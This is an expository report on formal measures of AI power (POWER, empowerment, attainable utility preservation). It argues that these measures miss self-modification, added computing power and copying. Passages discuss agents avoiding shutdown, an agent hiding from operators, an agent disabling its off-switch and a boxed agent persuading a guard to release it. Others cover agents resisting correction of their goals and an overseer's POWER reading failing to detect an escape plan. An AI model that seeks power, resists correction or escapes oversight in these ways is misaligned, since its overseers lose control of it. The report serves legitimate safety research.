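# Self-improvement, copying and added computing power as forms of power that option-based measures miss

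## How formal measures define power as available options

In research on artificial agents, power usually means the ability to achieve many different goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with almost anything. A person in handcuffs has little power because they can't achieve most goals. Since 2005, researchers have proposed several ways to measure power. Each uses a mathematical description of an agent's situation to calculate how many outcomes the agent could bring about, or how well it could do across a range of possible goals. These measures all count or value options. They also assume that the agent never changes. It is a single decision-maker with a fixed list of actions, and it can usually find the best plan without effort. But a real program may move to faster hardware, learn to plan better, gain a new tool or start a hundred copies of itself. Most people would call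 these gains in power, yet because of how the measures are defined, the measured power can stay the same or even fall.

Much of the interest in such measures comes from AI safety. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have each suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power because power helps with nearly any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other researchers, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, have doubted that machines would necessarily have such a drive. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute by defining power exactly and proving theorems about it.

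### States, actions and the best plan

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A state might be a position in a board game or the layout of a room with a robot in it. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

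To compare policies one adds up the rewards along the path that each produces, with later rewards counting for less:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy makes the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as the model allows. That largest sum, starting from state s under reward function R, is the optimal value, V_R(s). The definition doesn't account for how hard the policy is to find, so it applies in the same way to a four-state puzzle and the full game of chess.

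Turner and colleagues illustrate their ideas with a small graph in which each action has only one possible result. From the start state, the agent can enter a dead end, go left or go right. The dead end leads only back to itself. Going left leads through a connecting state to L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 or move to L2, but from L2 it must return to L1. Going right leads through another connecting state to R1 and R2, where the agent can stay at either state or move between them. The right side therefore offers every option the left side does, plus the option of staying at R2.

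### POWER as average success over many goals

The measure that Turner and colleagues build on this, which they write POWER, asks how well an agent would do on average if someone picked its goal at random. They draw a reward function from some distribution, compute the optimal value from state s, and average over the draws. Two corrections follow. The agent has no control over the fact that it is already in s, so they subtract the reward for being there. And since the sum of rewards grows without limit as γ approaches 1, they rescale it into a weighted average per step:

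POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions. In the simplest distribution, each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

At the dead end, the agent collects the same reward u at every step. The discounted sum after the first moment is γu/(1 − γ), which the scaling factor turns back into u. A uniform draw averages 1/2, so POWER at the dead end is 1/2. At R2, the agent can go to the larger of two rewards and stay there. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER there is 2/3. At L1, POWER is between these values. The agent can collect the larger of the two rewards on every odd step but must return to L1 on every even step, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is 0.61 at γ = 1/2 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because a more patient agent loses more by being unable to stay at L2.

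The values 1/2 and 2/3 are the first two terms of n/(n + 1), the expected maximum of n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The n draws divide the interval into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest draw lies just below the last gap. An agent that can immediately reach any one of n states and stay there permanently therefore has a POWER of n/(n + 1) under uniform rewards. This is 3/4 for three such states, 5/6 for five and 10/11 for ten. Going from n states to n + 1 adds only 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the second state adds about 0.17 and the eleventh less than 0.01.

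Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER cannot exceed the expected reward of the best state in the model. An agent reaches this ceiling if it can get to every state in one step and stay there. With eight states and uniform rewards, the ceiling is 8/9. They also show that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. A patient agent's POWER therefore changes much only through moves that are slow or impossible to undo.

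POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the average includes only one reward function, and that function gives reward only at the dead end, then the dead end has the highest POWER in the graph. Turner and colleagues accept this, and their theorems concern what holds across most ways of assigning rewards.

### Empowerment as information the agent can send into its own future

An older measure, empowerment, leaves goals out altogether. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actuators to the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey of the same name, remark that people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Being prepared seems good in itself, and empowerment is an attempt to measure how prepared an agent is.

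Think of the agent's actions as messages that it sends and its later sensor readings as messages that it receives. The mutual information between the two, I(A; S), is the uncertainty about the later reading minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all ways of choosing actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Noise lowers empowerment. If each of a thousand buttons lights a lamp at random, many outcomes are possible, but the agent's empowerment is zero because each lamp has the same chance of lighting whichever button the agent presses. The agent must also be able to sense the effect of its actions. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death.

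The usual version of empowerment looks n steps ahead and treats each sequence of n actions, fixed in advance, as a single action. In a deterministic world, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The standard illustration is a maze in which the agent can move in four directions or wait. In one step on open floor, it can reach five squares, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a dead end, it can reach two squares, which gives 1 bit. Over five steps there are 3,125 action sequences, but on open floor they lead to only 61 different squares, so the empowerment is 5.9 bits.

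Empowerment and POWER often agree on which places are good, but they can differ even on the small graph above. The agent can reach two states from L1 at any horizon, and two from R2, so both score 1 bit of empowerment, although the agent can settle in whichever state it likes only on the right. Turner and colleagues give further cases in an appendix. In one graph, the empowerment of a state keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even, so it has no long-run value, while POWER converges. In another case, an agent passes through one of two black states and then arrives at one of two red ones. The agent makes a single choice if the black state determines the red one, but two choices if every black state leads to both red ones. Empowerment is the same in both situations because the agent can reach two states at each step. POWER is higher in the second, where the agent can choose a good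 black state and a good red one independently. Turner and colleagues grant that counting whole paths instead of end points could fix this.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) counts whole paths when measuring empowerment, but shows that empowerment can still differ from the ability to attain goals. It compares empowerment with a measure built from the probability that a person would attain each goal on a list if they pursued it. In its example, a robot can offer a human one of two interfaces. The first has seven switches that respond to the human but serve no goal, and it blocks all four goals on the list. It allows 8³ = 512 different histories over three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second freezes the switches and lets the human attain whichever goal they choose, but it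 provides only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes the human's empowerment would pick the first and leave the human unable to attain any of the goals. In a more neutral test on 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, empowerment and a score derived from goal attainment ranked states in broadly similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement).

The switch example works because the list of goals is short. If every state had an independent reward, the switches would raise POWER too, because each setting of the board would then be a possible goal. How much the two families of measure differ in practice depends a good deal on the choice of goals.

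### Attainable utility and the penalty for changing it

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) used the third measure, attainable utility, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* to try to stop an agent from doing damage that its designers had forgotten to forbid. A factory robot with a slightly wrong reward function might break expensive equipment on its way across the floor, and correcting the reward function afterwards would not repair the equipment. Attainable utility is how much of a given goal an agent could achieve from its current state if it pursued that goal. Formally, it is Q_i(s, a), the value under reward function i of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

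The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its real task and charges it for altering its ability to achieve them. The comparison is with doing nothing for a step, written ∅:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes the adjusted reward

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where SCALE(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals whose attainable utilities after doing nothing would be 10, 6 and 4, and after some action would be 10, 2 and 7. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 3 = 7 and the scale is 20, so at λ = 0.67, the default setting in the experiments, the action costs about 0.23 in reward. The gain of 3 on the third goal costs the agent just as the loss of 4 on the second does.

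Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes absolute changes in what an agent could attain, so an increase in the agent's own ability counts as an impact. This includes gains nobody minds, such as a robot becoming better able to do its proper job, but it also covers an agent that will be switched off unless it interferes. Hiding from its operators would raise that agent's attainable utilities compared with shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Penalizing gains makes AUP a kind of power measure, but its formula covers only what the agent itself could attain, so it has problems once the agent can build other agents.

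The penalty also depends on how long the robot has to disable its off-switch. If it has two steps, a one-step comparison gives disabling the switch on the first step a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiments' γ of 0.996. The version of AUP that learned by trial and error, with no model of the world, failed the off-switch test for this reason. The suggested fix is to simulate further ahead, comparing the action followed by several idle steps with idling throughout.

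In a small grid world where the quick route pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner, AUP makes the agent take a slightly longer path that avoids this. Turner and colleagues were surprised that this worked with auxiliary goals that had so little to do with crates. They generated the goals at random, and five were enough. Turner recalled on the podcast AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why preserving the ability to do random things should protect anything people care about. Intuitively, abilities are linked, since an agent that dies can pursue none of its possible goals. He wrote the POWER paper to find out what about the structure of the world links them.

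### What the theorems claim

The central result of Turner and colleagues is that most reward functions favor keeping options open. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for any starting reward function or distribution over reward functions, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states support the claim as oppose it.

The small graph illustrates the proof. Suppose a reward function assigns 1 to L1 and L2 and 0 to every other state. Then L1 has value 1/(1 − γ) and R2 has value 0. Swapping the rewards of the two sides reverses these values. Since the right side contains an exact copy of the left, every reward function that gives L1 the higher value has a swapped version that gives R2 the higher value. The converse doesn't hold, because the right side also lets the agent stay in the second state. So the reward functions that favor L1 can never outnumber those that favor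 R2. Under some further conditions on the graph, the same argument shows that, at any discount rate, going right tends both to lead to higher POWER and to be optimal.

The requirement of exact copies is demanding, and Turner called it delicate. A further theorem relaxes it for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For such an agent, only the states or loops of states in which it can stay for ever matter. If one set of these contains a copy of another, optimal policies tend to finish in the larger set. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, while staying on leaves many final states open, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids shutdown. In the paper's example, the video game Pac-Man, being eaten by a ghost leads to one frozen "game over" screen, while survival leads to thousands of possible endings.

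Even within the model, the tendency to seek power has exceptions. On AXRP, Turner imagined that you could teleport to any place on Earth except one, and could spend an extra step on an upgrade that adds the missing place. The upgrade increases your power, but for most destinations you would go directly. In the paper's worked example, one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn rewards. The Pac-Man result also depends on a detail of the model. Turner conceded that if every death and every victory led to the same final screen, agents that maximize long-run average reward would have no particular tendency to stay alive.

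The gap between these results and real systems is larger still, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The theorems concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks hide part of the state. The theorems also count every shuffling of rewards equally, but designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expect the main conclusions to generalize. Turner went further on the AXRP podcast, saying that the paper by itself should not significantly change people's views about real-world AI risk. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much these and similar theorems bear on the case for existential risk from AI.

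Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, removes some of the restrictions by extending the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures. This strengthens the claim that agents will tend to move toward states that offer more options, but it does not change what counts as an option or whose options are counted.

### What the measures hold fixed

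These measures hold four things constant. One is the quality of planning, although real agents plan imperfectly and can get better at it. POWER and attainable utility both assume the best possible policy for every goal, and empowerment takes a maximum over all ways of acting. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment treats the controller as free to act, whatever strategy the agent actually follows. An appendix to the POWER paper sketches a variant for agents that cannot find the best policy.

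These measures also leave out the computer that does the planning, although a real agent can gain or lose processors and memory. In a standard MDP, the policy comes from outside the model, and no state describes the computer that calculates it. Minsky's AI sought the planet for its computing power, but an agent that is given the optimal policy has nothing left to compute.

The modeler also fixes the list of actions at the start, which limits the values the measures can take. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that empowerment over T steps cannot exceed T times the logarithm of the number of actions. The modeler can recompute empowerment after an agent gains a new limb or sensor, and Salge and colleagues regard such comparisons across bodies as a strength of the measure. But the earlier value does not account for the new limb unless the modeler had already included it in the model, and real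 agents learn skills and build tools that nobody listed.

Finally, each measure scores a single decision-maker, but a program can run many copies of itself at once. The standard definitions treat a copy that the agent starts as at best one more object in its surroundings, though *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends empowerment to groups.

Turner's own dissertation suggests how much these omissions might matter. To explain why he does not find an AI takeover ridiculous, he lists reasoning speeds up to a million times those of the brain, memory that is easy to extend, read and write access to the AI's own implementation, and copies running on thousands of hosts. The definition of POWER in chapter 4 has no term for any of them.

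## Why measures based on optimal policies give no credit for better thinking

### The winning lottery ticket

If the winning number in a lottery is already settled, buying the ticket with that number is a policy that wins. A measure that assumes the best possible policy therefore counts the win as available to the people in the queue, even though none of them knows which ticket it is and nobody would say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues raise this example themselves in an appendix to the POWER paper, and build a small MDP around it.

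In this MDP, the agent starts in a hall. Its number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In the hall, half the actions lead to a left room and half to a right room. In the left room, half lead to a first final state and half to a second. In the right room, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. The agent stays forever in whichever final state it reaches.

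With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 in the left room, which has two final states, and 3/4 in the right room, which has three. But an agent that has to learn by trying actions will practically never find the two special actions. For that agent, the right room amounts to one final state with an average reward of 1/2, so the left room is better and POWER ranks the rooms in the wrong order. If someone tells the agent which two actions are special, its average reward in the right room rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but its POWER there stays at 3/4.

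The reason is that the optimal value in the definition of POWER is itself a maximum over policies:

V_R(s) = max over π of V_R^π(s)

Here V_R^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from following policy π under reward function R. POWER takes the maximum of this value over policies for each goal, then averages over goals. The result depends on the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount rate and the distribution of goals. It does not depend on the policy the agent would actually follow, so improving that policy cannot change it.

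This might happen only because the model leaves thinking out. A model from 2016 makes it possible to check whether the value would rise if some of the agent's actions could rewrite its own program.

### Actions that also choose the next policy

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), an agent takes an action at each step and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes next. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy assigns an action to every history. This setup is more general than an MDP because the next percept may depend on the whole history. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's total is the discounted sum of these numbers, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

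Self-modification enters through the actions. Each one is a pair:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁)

The first part, ǎₜ, is a world action such as moving an arm. The second part, pₜ₊₁, is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The names could be computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into the policy it computes. An agent that doesn't modify itself names its current policy at every step. Everitt and colleagues let the agent switch to any named policy at any time. They say this overestimates what a real agent could do. Their model covers both a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, because both end up with a different policy.

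Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A program that learns a game by trial and error plays differently after a thousand games than after one, but a single policy, meaning a rule from histories to actions, describes everything it does. The set of policies therefore already contains every possible course of learning, and a maximum over that set gives no credit for learning either.

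### Why a chain of rewrites adds nothing to the maximum

Any starting policy π₁ outputs a world action ǎ₁ and a name p₂ before the first percept. The environment returns a percept e₁. The policy named p₂ then reads the history and outputs ǎ₂ and p₃, the environment returns e₂, and so on. Since the policies are deterministic, two runs from the same π₁ can differ only in their percepts. The percepts up to step t − 1 therefore determine which policies the agent has adopted and which world action it takes at step t.

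We can therefore write a rule that leaves out the names. For every sequence of world actions and percepts that can occur, the rule gives the world action that the agent would take at that point, after all its rewrites. For sequences that cannot occur, the rule can give any action. This rule is an ordinary policy that an agent that cannot modify itself could follow. Everitt and colleagues call it the associated world policy.

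The two policies have the same value. The environment responds only to world actions, so every percept has the same probability in both cases. The utility function looks only at world actions and percepts, so both cases earn the same expected utility. No self-modifying policy can therefore be worth more than the best ordinary one. It can't be worth less at best, either, because an agent can take the actions of the best ordinary policy and name itself at every step. (If that policy has no name, Everitt and colleagues prove that one can add a name for it without disturbing the result.) So:

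max over self-modifying policies = max over ordinary policies

The equation leaves out improvements to the agent's own program, as a small example shows. An agent has two buttons, A and B. After its first press, a light turns green or red with equal probability. On its second press, the agent earns 1 if it presses B on green or A on red, and otherwise earns nothing. Program 1 always presses A, so its expected reward is 1/2. Now suppose Program 1 also replaces itself, before the second press, with Program 2, which checks the light and presses the correct button. The expected reward rises to 1. The associated world policy is "press A, then press B on green and A on red", which an agent unable to rewrite itself could have followed from the start. The optimal value is therefore 1 whether or not the agent can rewrite itself.

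The equation holds for each goal separately, so it also holds for an average over goals. An MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so POWER, which is defined as a maximum over such policies, has the same value as it would with a maximum over all policies. The consequence for attainable utility preservation (AUP), which compares each action with doing nothing, is more worrying. If the agent stands still while installing a far better planner, and the attainable utilities are exact, this action and doing nothing have equal attainable utility for every auxiliary goal, so the penalty is zero however capable the agent becomes.

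### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that rewriting a policy take no time, energy or money. In the model, the agent chooses its next policy in the same step as it acts. If a rewrite instead took up a step in which the agent could do nothing and received no reward, and the world stayed as it was, the optimal value at the start of that step would be γ times what it is without the rewrite. At γ = 0.9, that is a loss of 10 percent. The measure would therefore fall while a real agent was becoming more capable, because an optimal agent would lose a step to an upgrade it has no use for.

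Rewrites must also not affect the agent's percepts. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly well protected. It rules out cases where a faster processor overheats the room, or where an operator notices that the program has changed and reacts. The agent and environment also take turns, and the environment waits for the agent's next action however long the computation takes, so an agent that thinks a thousand times faster gets no more moves than before.

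The list of world actions is also fixed, so a rewrite can change which of them the agent takes but cannot add any. The proof doesn't cover software that lets a robot control a new arm unless the arm's movements were on the list from the start.

Finally, the utility function must not depend on which program is running. Everitt and colleagues could have included a penalty for every rewrite, but they preferred not to, partly because some rewrites may be beneficial, such as one that speeds up computation and leaves behavior essentially the same. However, such a rewrite has no value in their model, because the model has no term for computation time.

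### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt and colleagues studied whether an agent that could rewrite itself would do so, and whether the rewritten agent would still serve the original goal. They did not set out to measure power. Omohundro had argued that an intelligent system would protect its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways an agent could evaluate the future, and found that whether it protects its goals depends on which one it uses.

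A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. In the paper's example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. By the hedonistic standard, this is the best possible move. It guarantees a total utility of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, and afterward the agent has no reason to care about chess. This is the only one of the three cases in which self-modification can raise the optimal value, and it does so by changing the utility function used to measure that value.

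An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its later actions as if its current policy would keep choosing them. It therefore gives the same value to every rewrite of its own code, good or ruinous, and has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful one. Everitt and colleagues remark that agents built on the assumption that actions can never affect the agent itself are typically ignorant in this sense.

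The realistic agent also keeps its current utility function, but it predicts that the policy it names will choose its next action. The realistic chess player leaves the bug alone, because its future self would otherwise play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Their proof assumes that the current policy acts optimally. If that policy named a successor that would act badly after some percept, its choice would not be optimal, because naming π₁ would have had a higher value. The successor therefore acts optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to the policy it names.

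On this account, self-modification is therefore harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its rewrites and judges them by its current utility function. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor could contain terrible instructions for situations that never come up. Harm is also judged by the original goal, which may be a bad one. A realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function.

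An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) supports the same conclusion. Hibbard proved that if an agent's policy outputs both an action and the next policy, and the agent chooses the best such pair at every step, it will keep the policy it has. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. If another policy had a strictly higher value, it would still do better than the agent's own policy at some later point in the history. That is a contradiction, because the agent's own policy by definition takes the best available option at every point.

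Hibbard's last assumption is that an agent breaks ties in favor of staying the same, which he defended by asking why an agent would bother to rewrite itself for no gain. Everitt and colleagues show, without this assumption, that an optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard showed only that one optimal policy makes no changes to itself. They point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, which can destroy themselves if they break a tie in favor of changing.

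Hibbard saw that his proposition appears to imply that an agent would never improve its own model of the world. He answered that an agent can't judge a better predictive model by looking forward, because it would have to forecast with the model it already has. It has to find the better model by looking back over its history, which the framework already assumes it does. The framework therefore builds better prediction into the agent from the start, as it does better planning. Hibbard added that the agent's physical implementation lies outside the framework, although an agent might modify it to gain computing resources.

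### Agents that are not optimal

These theorems all start with an agent that already acts optimally. It achieves everything it could, so no rewrite can improve its results. Any other agent achieves less than it could, and a rewrite may narrow that gap, as in the button example, or widen it. The theorems therefore don't show that self-improvement is pointless for rational agents in general.

The realistic value function can reflect this kind of improvement when it is applied to a particular policy. "Always press A" has a value of 1/2, and "press A, then switch to Program 2" has a value of 1. The difference disappears only when one takes the maximum over all policies. An obvious fix is to put the agent's own policy back into the formula. Turner and colleagues sketch a version of POWER that does this with a policy-finding function, which returns the policy the agent would come up with for each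 goal.

What happens when the assumption of optimality fails only slightly? Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked this out for the same model. They considered an agent that may choose an action worth up to ε less than the best one. Their measure of the damage is the gap between the value attainable from some future time onwards and the value that the agent attains. In the worst case, after t steps of possible self-modification, the gap reaches, up to a constant factor,

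min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

This grows exponentially with t because of discounting. At the first step, the agent discounts a loss that begins at step t by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹. A loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t therefore counts as only ε, and the agent may accept a rewrite that causes it. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a gap of 0.01 at step 1 and about 0.21 at step 30. By step 67 the gap has reached its maximum of 10, which means the agent has lost all the value it could have gained.

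Agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong information do better. Tětek and colleagues prove that if an agent's utility function, beliefs or discount rate are slightly off, the ability to self-modify adds nothing to the worst-case loss, and the loss does not grow over time. With a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss stays at about 0.2. Such an agent never makes a change that it judges to be bad, and its judgments are nearly right.

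These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline in this way. They also assume unlimited power to self-modify and no human who steps in to correct the agent. Still, the harmlessness theorem doesn't carry over to agents that are merely close to optimal. Their measure also shows that an optimal-policy measure misses the agent's deterioration. The attainable value in a given state of the environment is the same for the deteriorated agent as for the original one, so POWER, which averages attainable values, would also be the same, even after the agent had become useless for every goal.

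### Optimal value as an upper bound

Defenders of these measures can accept this criticism and still argue that the measures are useful as upper bounds. No policy is worth more than the best policy, so POWER is never lower than the average value that a real agent with the same actions could obtain. For safety, overestimating an agent's power is better than underestimating it. Overseers also don't have to judge how clever the agent is, which is hard to assess and may change quickly. If an agent's POWER were low, its operators could relax, because no amount of self-improvement could raise the average value it obtains above that bound.

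This argument is good when the bound is low. An agent that is in a dead end or has been permanently switched off can do little, however well it thinks. But for a capable agent in a rich environment, the bound is nearly always high. Turner has remarked, in connection with AUP, that even confining a superintelligence to a box hardly lowers its near-optimal attainable utility, and he wondered whether anything short of shutdown would change its optimal power very much. One of the many messages the agent could send may persuade a guard to let it out, and a maximum over policies selects that message just as it selects the winning lottery ticket.

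Suppose the right sequence of 100 messages is certain to get the agent released, each message takes one step, and γ = 0.999. Even if the agent earns nothing while it is in the box, its optimal value there is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, of its value outside. The box therefore reduces its optimal value by less than a tenth, whether or not the agent has any idea what to write. The limit is tighter still for a change that the agent can make in one step and undo in another. Such a change alters POWER by at most 1 − γ, or 0.001 here. This applies to an upgrade that is as quick to install and remove, even if the modeler includes the upgrade as a separate state.

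Turner proposed rescaling the AUP penalty so that small changes in attainable utility would still count. That helps when the change is small, but a rewrite that affects only the agent's planning doesn't change the optimal value at all, so its penalty is zero at any scale.

A commenter on Turner's proposal went further, arguing that in a deterministic world, an agent that plans perfectly never learns anything new about how much reward it can obtain, so its attainable utility, meaning what it expects to achieve overall, never changes. Suppose a reward of 10 lies three steps ahead and γ = 0.9. At the start, the optimal value is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. One step later it is 8.1 because the reward is nearer, but discounted back to the start it is still 7.29. If the optimal plan includes buying a factory or taking control of a power grid during those steps, the initial value of 7.29 already includes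 what those actions contribute.

The commenter's point applies to the agent's own goal. Attainable utility for other goals can still change, because the agent isn't following the best policy for those. This is an advantage of measures like POWER and the original AUP that consider many goals. One reply to the objection was that people intuitively think of power as opportunities that are easy to exploit, roughly those that an agent of human intelligence could notice and use. On that view, coming into money increases power even if a perfect planner would have foreseen it. This seems right, but it replaces the maximum over all policies with what some limited agent could find, which the upper-bound defense was meant to avoid.

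So the bound is valid, at least while the agent's actions stay on the modeler's list, but it gives little information about how far below it an agent falls. If an overseer recorded POWER every day while a boxed agent worked out how to talk its way past the guard, the reading would be the same the day before the agent found the right words as the day after.

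## Measuring the power of an agent that cannot find the best plan

### Replacing the best policy with the one the agent would find

The most direct way to fix POWER is to keep the average over goals and change only the policy used to compute it. In the appendix that contains the lottery example, Turner and colleagues introduce a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. For a perfect planner, pol returns an optimal policy. For an agent that knows nothing about its world, it returns the same random policy whatever the goal.

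The repaired measure is

POWER_pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) × V_R^pol(s′)]

The calculation starts with a goal R drawn at random, for which pol returns a policy. The agent takes the action this policy chooses in s, which leads to a next state s′. The discounted reward the agent would collect from s′ onward under the same policy, multiplied by 1 − γ, gives an average reward per step. The agent's power in s is the average of this number over goals and over any randomness in the policy or the world. At γ = 1, where the sum would be infinite, the definition takes a limit. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, the result equals the original POWER. Because the sum starts at s′, one step later than in the original, the reward for being in s does not need to be subtracted.

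Turner and colleagues apply this to the lottery example with a very patient agent (γ = 1), for which only the final state matters. Of the five final states, the two in the left room and one of the three in the right room are easy to find. The table below gives the scores with uniform rewards, including a row for four outcomes, a stage that Turner and colleagues skip.

| What the agent can do | Hall | Left room | Right room |
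|---|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Find the three easy outcomes | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Find four outcomes | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Find all five outcomes | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

For an agent that can find only the three easy outcomes, the repaired measure ranks the left room higher, which reverses the order under optimal play. The measure also reflects learning, since the score in the hall rises from 1/2 to 5/6 when the agent gains only information and the building stays the same. Naming one of the special actions takes about ten billion digits, or roughly four gigabytes of data.

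The random agent scores 1/2 because pol returns the same policy for every goal. Its path therefore does not depend on the rewards, and every state along it has an average reward of 1/2. Any agent that follows one policy for every goal scores 1/2 everywhere, however skilful that policy is. A program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else would score no better than one that moves at random. That is reasonable for a measure of general ability, but a low score does not show that a narrow system is harmless.

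### Computing power in a world of 999 plans

An example invented for this report shows how the repair treats computing power. An agent has 999 plans. Each leads in one step to its own final state, where the agent stays, and each goal gives every final state an independent random value between 0 and 1. The agent can't tell how good a plan is for its goal without checking it, which takes computation. It can check k plans before it has to act, and it carries out the best of those.

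The best of k uniform draws averages k/(k + 1), so POWER_pol is 0.5 for an agent that can check only one plan, 0.9 for one that can check 9, and 0.99 for one that can check 99. The original POWER is 0.999 for all of these agents, because they all have the same 999 plans.

How much a faster computer seems to add depends on the goals. With uniform rewards, going from 99 checks to 999 raises the average by only 0.009, because a handful of random tries already finds a very good plan. If each goal instead gives 1 to a single plan and 0 to the rest, like the combination of a safe, the expected result with k checks is k/999, and the same increase in checks raises it from about 0.1 to 1. Uniform rewards make most goals easy to satisfy, so they understate how much extra computation helps when a task has few solutions.

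Extra options can also hurt an agent with limited computing power. If we add another 999 plans that fail under every goal, the original POWER stays at 0.999. But the agent that can check 9 plans now spends about half its checks on these failing plans, and its average result falls from 0.9 to about 0.8.

Suppose the agent can buy a machine that raises its number of checks from 9 to 99. If goals concern only the outcomes of plans, a very patient agent has an optimal POWER of 0.999 both before and after the purchase. But goals might also depend on which machine the agent ends up with. "Plan 17 with the old machine" and "plan 17 with the new machine" are then different final states with separate rewards, and there are 1,998 final states in all. Assume that the agent cannot undo the purchase and must carry out some plan, so idling isn't a further outcome. Before the purchase, it can reach all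 1,998 final states, and its optimal POWER is 1998/1999, or about 0.9995. Afterwards, it can reach only 999 of them, and its optimal POWER falls to 999/1000, or 0.999.

The purchase moves optimal POWER in the wrong direction. The measure falls by 0.0005, because the purchase rules out every future with the old machine, while the agent's average result rises by 0.09, from 0.9 to 0.99. If the agent could return the machine, all 1,998 final states would stay within reach and optimal POWER would not change.

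### What the policy-finding function leaves out

In the definition, the modeler supplies pol as an input, and nothing the agent does can change it. Turner and colleagues remark that bounded agents gain power both by improving pol and by moving to states where POWER_pol is higher. The formula can compare states, but it has no term for improving pol. In the 999-plan world, a modeler who puts in a 9-check agent gets 0.9 and one who puts in a 99-check agent gets 0.99, but neither calculation includes the purchase that turns the first agent into the second.

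One extension is to let pol depend on the state, so that pol(R, γ, s) is the policy the agent would find if it planned in s. If the state records which machine the agent owns, pol reflects a search of 9 plans before the purchase and 99 after it. POWER_pol then rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so buying the machine counts as seeking power.

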